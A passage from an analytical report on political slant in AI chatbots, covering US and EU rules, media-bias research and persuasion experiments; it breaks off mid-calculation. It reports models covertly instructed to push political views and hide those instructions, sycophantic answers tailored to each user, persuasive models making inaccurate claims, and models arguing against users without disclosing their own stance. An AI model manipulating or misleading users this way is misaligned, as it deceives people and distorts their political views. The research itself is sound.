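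In December 2025, the White House budget office issued Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on how agencies should apply the order. The memo does not require agencies to measure bias, though people sometimes describe it that way. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its training, a user guide and a way to report bad answers, which can be an ordinary inbox. They may also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, but only if they decide they need them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

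Hickok (2026) objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the outcome as a set of transparency requirements.

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, turned the principles into contract language and then removed most of it. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that the March draft called DEI an "ideological dogma". Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June draft was stricter because it would have required contractors to ensure compliance rather than make commercial efforts to comply.

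The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgements and calls for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. GSA must still complete formal rulemaking before the clause becomes a permanent regulation. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October and told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

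A government has a fair case for setting such terms. Any large customer can specify what it wants, and an official who asks a model to summarise evidence on rents should not get political advocacy. Some of the optional questions would be useful under any administration. For example, asking companies whether they changed their model to comply with another government's rules could expose censorship in a product built on a Chinese model.

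Neutrality is hard to enforce because no agreed baseline exists, so the official doing the checking has to supply one. Suppose a model, asked about housing, mentions racial discrimination by landlords. One administration might call this unsolicited ideology, and the next might say the same of a model that left it out. A vendor that wants to keep its contract has reason to learn which view the current administration holds. The order gives an example of dogma from only one side of American politics. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said DEI was the order's main target.

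Several critics think the final clause reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says an administration could still interpret the clause to advance a political agenda, but the shorter version leaves less room to do so.

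The American rules are far narrower than China's, which apply to every public chatbot. The American rules would affect ordinary users only if companies changed the model they sell to everyone to satisfy one customer. This is plausible because separate versions cost money, but there is no direct evidence of it. OpenAI published its bias test eleven weeks after the order, when it was unclear how companies could comply, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted. OpenAI describes the test as the result of months of work, so the timing is weak evidence that the order prompted it.

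### Disclosure of training data in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, mainly so that copyright holders and others can protect their interests. It does not require the models to be politically neutral. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the use of licensed, user and AI-generated data, and the most heavily scraped web domains. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can issue fines.

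With such a list, a researcher could match domains to ratings of news outlets, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did with crawler blocks, and check whether one side's outlets dominate. This has an advantage over the American order because no official has to decide what the right balance is.

The list would reveal much less about the slant that matters most. Most copies of Chinese state-coordinated text were on ordinary websites, so a list of domains would not identify them. It would also not show how often the developer repeated each page in training. The template covers post-training data only in outline, and a company does not have to publish its instructions to raters, its reward model or its system prompt. An EU summary for Grok would not have revealed any of the July 2025 changes.

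### Openness in place of neutrality

Buyl and colleagues conclude that regulators should require transparency about design choices instead of trying to enforce neutrality, which they consider so poorly defined that it is open to political abuse. They also want regulators to prevent monopolies, so that people can choose among models with different outlooks. De Bie told Dolan that journalism cannot be free of values either, and that liberal democracies responded by protecting the freedom of the press.

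Grok provides some evidence for publishing system prompts. Because xAI had published Grok's, journalists could trace a change in its answers to a particular instruction within days. Without the prompts, they would have seen the answers shift to the right without knowing why. However, publication did not stop xAI from making the changes, and most people who used Grok that week probably never read the prompt.

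Published instructions also do not reliably predict a model's answers. Grok looked up Musk's opinions without being instructed to, and Gemini produced images of Black Nazi soldiers that nobody had requested. Reward models are even harder to interpret, since publishing one would mean releasing billions of numbers. Openness about how a company builds a model therefore needs to be combined with tests of what the model writes.

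The comparison with the press also has a weakness, because most of the leading American models have leaned the same way in audits. A reader can buy a conservative newspaper, but choosing a different AI company has not guaranteed a very different outlook. Disclosing a model's instructions does not make its false answers acceptable, either. If Gab had printed Arya's instructions on its home page, users would have known how Arya had been told to answer, but its answers about the Holocaust would have been just as false.

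On questions of value, such as whether tenants' security is worth a smaller supply of flats, openness is still the better rule for a government to impose, because it does not require officials to decide which answer is neutral. A workable rule would require companies to keep a dated public archive of their system prompts and written principles, and to let outside researchers test the versions before and after each change. Researchers with different politics could then write their own questions, and no agency would set a pass mark.

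## How model bias compares with media bias

Researchers have studied slanted newspapers and television for much longer than slanted chatbots, and in a few cases they have found effects on official vote counts. How far those results apply to language models depends on how closely a chatbot's answer resembles a news report.

### Gatekeeping, agenda-setting and framing

Gatekeeping is the selection of what gets published, as when editors decide which events deserve a story. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla describe a version they call "partisan coverage filtering". Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this means a network reports information or leaves it out depending on whether it helps the network's side.

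A chatbot that searches the web also selects sources. A search may return dozens of pages on rent control, but the answer will use only a few. Chatbots often choose sources badly. A test of eight AI search tools published by the Columbia Journalism Review found that they invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals, even when the publisher had a licensing deal. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure combines three faults, so it does not show how many answers were slanted. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the most professional-looking answers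 were the most likely to contain buried errors.

Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects people think about. A newspaper that leads with crime every day can make crime an election issue without taking a position on it. The concept fits chatbots least well, because the user normally picks the subject. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans talked to a chatbot about little-known political topics, and 80.7% of the opening questions took the form "What is...?" The chatbot still selects which considerations to raise. One of the topics was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and an answer could begin with religious commitment or with the difficulty of leaving an abusive spouse. Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa are a rare case of a chatbot introducing the subject itself.

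Framing means presenting something in a way that favours one interpretation. For example, a rent cap can be called a "tenant protection" or a "price control". Journalists choose the frame in a newspaper, but users often supply it in a conversation with a chatbot. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that assumptions in a question have a large effect on the answer, so the answer's frame may come partly from the user.

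### Owners and audiences

A news outlet may be slanted because its owner wants it to be or because its audience does. In 2010, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared these two explanations using American daily newspapers. They measured slant by how often a newspaper used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' political preferences accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less.

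Television may be different. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that Fox News would have attracted the most viewers if its slant had been much closer to the centre. If so, viewer demand cannot fully explain how conservative the channel is. This conclusion depends on a statistical model of what viewers like, so it is less direct than counting phrases.

Chatbots show signs of slant from both owners and customers. Elon Musk's public complaints preceded changes to Grok's instructions, which looks like slant from an owner. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) predicts that AI will become more partisan to satisfy customers on each side, because no answer could please everyone. But a sycophantic chatbot can slant its answers to suit each user, whereas a newspaper has to choose an audience because it prints the same edition for all its readers. A chatbot company could therefore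 serve both sides without a second product.

### Fox News and the 2000 election

It is hard to show that slanted news changes votes, because people choose outlets they already agree with. Fox viewers would probably vote Republican more often than other people even if the channel had no influence.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) avoided this problem by comparing towns instead of viewers. Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade local cable companies to carry it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000, it was on cable in 20% of the 9,256 towns in the study. Whether a town had it depended partly on which cable company served the town. AT&T offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed with the channel later, offered it in 7.5%.

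DellaVigna and Kaplan measured how much the Republican share of the presidential vote rose between 1996 and 2000. Before adjustment, it rose less in towns with Fox (5.9 percentage points) than in towns without it (7.1). But the towns with Fox were larger and more urban, and had almost twice as many channels. The researchers therefore gave more weight to towns with more voters and adjusted for population and cable system. Fox then added about 0.4 points when they compared towns within the same congressional district, and about 0.7 within the same county.

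The effect appears only after adjustment, and an earlier draft of the study had found none, so it needs checking. In the strongest check, towns that had Fox by 2000 had not been moving toward the Republicans any faster than similar towns between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Martin and Yurukoglu also confirmed the approximate size of the effect with new data, using a different source of chance variation, the channel's position in the cable line-up, which affects how many people come across it. They found that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008 as Fox gained viewers and became more conservative.

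Because Fox reached only about 35% of households in 2000, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate its national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. This is small compared with the overall 3.5-point swing to the Republicans in their sample. But George W. Bush won Florida, the decisive state, by 537 votes, and they conclude that Fox probably decided the election.

The Republican vote share in Senate races also rose by 0.7 points, although Fox gave most Republican Senate candidates no direct coverage, which suggests that the channel changed viewers' general outlook. Part of the effect came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic areas. DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether the effect came from slanted reporting or from the choice of topics that favour Republicans, such as national security. If Fox influenced voters mainly through its choice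 of topics, a chatbot with the same slant would have less influence, because its users choose most of the topics.

### The persuasion rate

A half-point change in a town's vote could mean that a channel persuaded a few of its many viewers or many of its few. The persuasion rate $f$ adjusts for the size of the audience and for the people who already agreed:

$$f=\frac{\text{change in behaviour}}{\text{change in exposure}\times\text{share not already persuaded}}$$

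Imagine two similar towns with 1,000 adults each. In the town without the channel, 400 people vote for the party it supports. In the other town, 100 more people watch the channel and 406 vote for the party. Behaviour has changed by 0.006, exposure by 0.1, and the share not already persuaded is 0.6, so

$$f=\frac{0.006}{0.1\times 0.6}=0.1.$$

Of the 100 extra viewers, 60 would not have voted for the party anyway, and the channel persuaded six of them, or 10%.

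The calculation for Fox differs slightly because it uses shares of votes cast, and many adults do not vote. Within districts, the Republican share rose by 0.42 points and the audience by 12.7 points, which gives a persuasion rate of 3.4%. The comparison within counties gives 8.3%. Both figures count everyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour makes the audience less than a third as large and raises the rates to 11.6% and 28.3%. The range of 3–28% in the study's summary therefore reflects different definitions of a viewer as well as uncertainty about votes. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan use 4–8% as their baseline and calculate a separate rate for nonvoters whom the channel led to vote.

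DellaVigna and Kaplan also calculated persuasion rates from other researchers' experiments:

| Influence | Behaviour measured | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, counting anyone who recalled watching | Voting Republican | 3–8% |
| Fox News, counting viewers of half an hour or more | Voting Republican | 12–28% |
| A free subscription to the Washington Post | Saying one voted Democratic | 11% |
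| One 30-second political advert in a laboratory | Intending to vote for its sponsor | 8% |
| A visit from a door-to-door canvasser | Voting at all | 12–26% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. Getting a sympathetic person to vote differs from changing someone's choice of party, and an intention stated minutes after an advert may not last until election day. In the newspaper experiment, a free subscription to the conservative Washington Times also raised the Democratic vote, though not significantly, so the Post's slant may not have caused its effect.

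The persuasion rate formula counts people who switch, so it needs a yes-or-no outcome such as a vote. An experiment in which a chatbot moves people by an average of five points on a 100-point opinion scale does not give a persuasion rate, because that average could come from a few people who changed their minds completely or from many who moved slightly.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla studied partisan television in a randomised experiment in 2020. According to CJR (2022), they recruited voters who regularly watched Fox and saw less than half an hour of CNN a month. Fortune (2022) puts the final sample at 763 people. They watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. The researchers offered more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month, and quizzed them to check that they did. This group averaged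 nearly six hours of CNN a week.

According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the CNN group was then 6 points more likely than viewers who had kept to their usual habits to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They thought worse of Donald Trump and noticed more bias in Fox, but they did not change their party.

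The two channels had covered different things that month. CNN spent far more time on the severity of the pandemic, for example, while Fox implied that Biden wanted to defund the police. People changed their views on the subjects CNN had covered, according to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version that the Journal of Politics published in 2025. This is good evidence for gatekeeping, since CNN gave them information that their usual channel had left out.

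Most of the viewers went back to Fox, and Kalla told the magazine that many of the effects appeared to have dissipated, although the later data were inconclusive. The Fox News effect, by contrast, did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, while people could keep watching. Slanted news probably needs repetition to keep its influence, and it is unclear how many people get six hours of political content a week from a chatbot for a month, or about 25 hours in total.

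### Where chatbots differ from news outlets

Privacy probably makes a chatbot's influence stronger. A newspaper's rivals can quote a slanted article and reply to it, but a chatbot gives each answer to one person, and the next person gets different wording. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating its chatbot tests weeks later will probably produce different results, because answers depend on factors such as the date and the user's location and language. Researchers can still measure an average slant, but by the time they publish it, the people who read the slanted answers have turned to other matters.

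Merging sources also makes bias harder for readers to allow for. A newspaper opinion column is signed, and a reader who knows that a think tank funded by landlords wrote it can take that into account. A chatbot may combine that column with a government report and a news story in one paragraph, all in the same tone.

People also tend to know where a newspaper or channel stands, while companies usually present their chatbots as neutral. This difference matters less than it seems, because recognising a slant does not appear to protect people much. If viewers discounted Fox's bias once they recognised it, the channel's effect should have faded as its reputation spread. By 2004 the effect was, if anything, larger, although a growing audience could have hidden some fading. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced no less than those who did not.

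A few companies supply most of the popular chatbots, and in American audits their models have mostly leaned the same way. Having so few suppliers could also strengthen a chatbot's influence. The Fox effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which DellaVigna and Kaplan take as a sign that competition limits persuasion.

However, Fox was well to the right of the other television news available in 2000, so it gave many viewers something new. Regular readers of popular American news sites would find little new in a chatbot that has learned those sites' moderate leftward lean. The chatbot could have more effect on someone who uses it instead of watching Fox.

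Chatbot users, unlike newspaper readers, can also question their source and ask it for the best opposing argument, which should weaken its influence. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people often followed up by asking for a topic's pros and cons, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. But when they had to divide a city's budget, 48% asked what the chatbot thought of the allocation. People may therefore get both sides when they want information, but often ask for a recommendation when they want help with a decision.

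Adapting to the user could increase or reduce a chatbot's influence on opinion. If people trust a chatbot that seems to share their values, adapting makes its answers more persuasive. But answers that repeat what users already believe can do little to change their opinions, and are unlikely to win over the other side's voters the way Fox News did.

### Partisan sites in election answers

American political groups run websites that look like independent local newspapers. Researchers call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reports that NewsGuard had counted at least 1,265 of them, more than there were real newspaper sites in the country.

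In September 2026, NewsGuard published a test of whether chatbots cite partisan news sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site, and only one of those 81 identified the site as partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers from each chatbot, so smaller differences mean little. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7%, for instance, are two answers apart.

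Two partisan sites about Alaska's Senate race have names that don't reveal their backers. American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet, reported these ties in August and said it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. A reader cannot tell from a citation alone who is behind either site, just as a reader cannot tell where state media text came from when it is copied onto ordinary websites. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

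Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These figures add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, which would make the difference a structural bias. Conservative groups could probably narrow the gap by publishing more.

NewsGuard chose prompts involving the 12 sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. An answer can also cite a site without adopting its slant. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

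The audit also does not show whether the same voters would have done better with a search engine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by NPR with NewsGuard, made that comparison for foreign propaganda. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. The criteria differed, however. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or did not challenge one, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. If partisan local sites follow the same pattern, a voter who switches from a search engine to a chatbot will see them about as often as before, but one who switches from a local newspaper will see them more often.

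The audit did not measure whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently, but the possible audience is already substantial. Novaknown cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 13% of American adults said they got news from chatbots. In 2000, 17.3% of Americans in the audience survey that DellaVigna and Kaplan used had watched Fox News in the past week.

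## Whether slanted answers change what people think

The fourth premise of the argument is that slanted answers change people's minds. Experiments have found anything from large shifts after a nine-minute conversation to almost none after eight weeks. Much of the difference comes from the instructions researchers gave the model.

Most of the experiments test instructed persuasion, in which researchers tell a model to change the participant's mind. Others test a hidden slant, in which researchers give the model a side to take and conceal this from the participant. A few use the model as its developer released it, with only the slant left by its training, or default slant. Claims about biased training data concern the default slant, so the other experiments test them only indirectly. Instructed persuasion gives a rough upper limit on how much one conversation can change someone's opinion. A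 hidden slant resembles the effect of a company editing a system prompt, as xAI did with Grok.

### Models told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with a model that argued for a fixed position. The study, since published in *Science*, covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, which took nine minutes on average. They moved 9.4 points toward the model's position compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points.

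The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so a chatbot may influence people more than a short article making the same case.

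The more persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For a model that combined the most persuasive features, the researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

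In the first experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after one short conversation. The immediate effect was therefore more than twice as large as the lasting one.

Lin and colleagues published similar experiments in *Nature* in 2025, with models that argued for candidates in three national elections. Models arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved the other side's voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about their candidates.

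Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign adverts in experiments with 19,145 Americans. Chatbots arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. However, the chatbots made longer arguments, typically writing more than 600 words, while the advert lasted 30–60 seconds.

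In both experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Concentrating on facts made Claude slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the British finding about information does not hold for every model. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how long these effects lasted.

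In the second experiment, every participant initially disagreed with the chatbot, so the results are roughly comparable to the persuasion rates that researchers have calculated for television. Chatbots arguing for the liberal position won over about 17–26% of its opponents, depending on the model. Those arguing for the conservative position led about 8–12% of the liberal policies' supporters to stop supporting them. Estimates for Fox News range from 3% to 28%, but they measure votes in an election rather than answers given minutes later. The liberal and conservative chatbots may have had different success rates because they argued with different people, the first with opponents of each policy and the second with supporters.

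### Models with a hidden slant

Fisher and colleagues used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 strongly liberal, strongly conservative or neutral, and assigned one version at random to each participant. In one task, people played a mayor who divides money among four services, and they could revise their budget after consulting the chatbot. Many moved toward the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party's. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the budget:

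| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The liberal and conservative versions used much the same rhetorical techniques but focused on different considerations. The conservative version emphasised the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version emphasised a more equitable society. This framing resembles that of a slanted newspaper.

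In the other task, people learned about obscure policies, including the Lacey Act, a wildlife law that liberals tend to support. The conservative chatbot reduced support for such policies among members of both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties toward the liberal position. That shift could reflect GPT-3.5's default slant, or most people may support a law against wildlife trafficking once they read a plain description of it.

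These slants were much cruder than anything a mainstream chatbot has by default, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

A hidden slant in a writing tool can also influence the views people express. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write a short essay on whether social media is good for society, using an autocomplete tool that suggested text favouring one side. The views people expressed shifted toward that side by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is a large effect. Some of this shift may come from people accepting the tool's wording to save effort. Fisher and colleagues note that other studies of slanted writing suggestions found no influence.

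All these experiments assigned people a subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when discussing jobs. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

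Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, hidden argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect of hidden argument on that question could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that its effect grew over time.

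The chatbot seldom found an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more opportunities. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received it, which was 51 percentage points:

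$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07.$$

This assumes the instruction had no effect on people who never received the argument. The result is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so low exposure explains only part of the difference.

This is strong evidence that a company would achieve little by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations, but weaker evidence about slanted training data. A model's default slant appears when the user asks about politics, so the model doesn't have to bring the subject up, and the slant can affect many subjects at once.

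A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to this situation. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a lasting effect when people discuss the subject with the chatbot.

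### Models with their default slant

Two studies come close to testing how the slant that training leaves in a model affects people's opinions. In the first, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 before the 2024 election. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden. After the conversations, his lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%.

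Only 36 people changed their choice, however, and 16 of them went from no preference to Biden. Participants also divided 100 points between the candidates to show how far they leaned toward each. On this measure, support for Biden rose 1.5–2.3 points more than in a control group of 240 people. Trump supporters moved by 2.5 points on average, and Biden supporters did not move, partly because many had already given Biden all 100 points.

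The system prompt also instructed the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply, and not to reveal this instruction. Commercial chatbots usually avoid giving such opinions. The direction of the slant came from training, but the prompt made the models express it, so the experiment probably overstates the effect the same models would have had without it.

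The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members wrote down their own thoughts without using a chatbot, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of learning about the candidates as well as the effect of a slanted presentation. Participants also help shape the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of any particular thing the chatbot wrote.

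*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by giving people fixed texts. The 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

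| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, with a liberal framing | 3.67 |

Compared with Wikipedia's text, the default summaries shifted readers' opinions about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones did. The default summaries' effect was small, at 0.14 standard deviations, but the researchers had only told the model to write as a "historian and teacher", not to take a side. GPT-4o's summaries still had a liberal framing without that instruction.

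This is the best direct support for the premise, but it is thin. It rests on two events, both protests, and on opinions measured immediately after reading. The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately, perhaps because the groups were smaller. Not everyone accepts Wikipedia as a neutral reference point, either. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's account left participants more liberal than Wikipedia's did, and people who think Wikipedia leans left would consider the true slant larger.

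In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, describes the effects as modest but suggests that they "could compound" in people who often use chatbots for facts. No experiment has tested whether the effects of a default slant compound. The weekly surveys in the basic-income experiment weigh against the idea, but participants encountered the argument so rarely that little effect could have accumulated.

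A model's default slant may also fail to reach the user. Pradhan and Fore (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models for advice on contested questions. On public policy, three adopted the user's position and amplified it, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. The internal activity of the model that followed the user's politics most closely still showed which side the model itself took. A model can therefore have a slant that doesn't influence anyone who states a view first. When models did argue against the user, 85% of the replies did not mention that the model had its own position.

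### Why the effects differ so much

The results that use standard deviations are roughly comparable:

| What people received | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 |
| One paid discussion of social media, with a hidden slant (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| Default GPT-4o summaries of two historical events, compared with Wikipedia's (Shu and colleagues) | 0.14 |
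| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 0.03 |

Attention probably explains much of the difference. In the first three cases, the researchers had people concentrate on the subject, whereas in the eight-week experiment people came across the argument while trying to do something else. Someone who wants help with a job application has little reason to think about a passing remark on basic income. Hackenburg and colleagues anticipated this problem and doubted that people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a study.

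The amount of argument matters too. In the eight-week experiment, the sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words in a conversation where the subject arose, and the average participant had two or three such conversations. The total over eight weeks was therefore smaller than the 212 words in the single open conversation. By comparison, the Fox viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN saw nearly six hours of it a week. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings changed their minds no more than those whose conversations had offered the fewest, even though they received more than twice as many of these short arguments. This suggests that a chatbot needs to develop an argument at some length, or answer the user's objections, to have much influence.

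Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opportunity to make the argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Among those with an opportunity in the seven days before it, the effect was 0.059. The comparison is only suggestive, because who was in each group depended on what people chose to talk about.

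People's opinions are easier to change on subjects they have not thought about much. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure policies for this reason, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections. The results for presidential candidates fit this. Potter and colleagues found shifts of about 2 points, even with models that volunteered their opinions.

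The effect may depend on how strongly a person holds their views, as well as on the subject. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found signs among its 336 participants that people with moderate views were more open to a chatbot's arguments, while some with extreme views became more entrenched. Potter and colleagues also saw a little entrenchment. After talking to a model that favoured Biden, 58 of the 312 Trump supporters leaned less toward Trump, but 15 leaned toward him more. An average can hide such opposite shifts.

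The size of the slant also differs between experiments. A model instructed to argue one side leaves out the other, while a default answer usually contains both sides and gives one slightly more weight. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the effect of default slant by scaling down the results of instructed persuasion by a fixed factor. A mildly slanted answer might have a small fraction of the effect, or a larger effect than expected because readers take it for a neutral summary.

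### Whether it helps to know about the slant

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed its bias, but noticing did not seem to protect them from its influence. This evidence is limited because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and with about 100 people in each party, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

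The open conversation about basic income had a similar result. Participants rated that chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than people who chatted about an unrelated subject rated theirs, but it still changed their opinions a great deal. People can recognize an attempt to persuade them and find the arguments convincing anyway.

An explicit warning beforehand has more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also described the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change each participant's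 belief in three rounds of conversation.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 after the strongest one. The warning therefore reduced persuasion by

$$\frac{1.20-0.86}{1.20}\approx 28\%,$$

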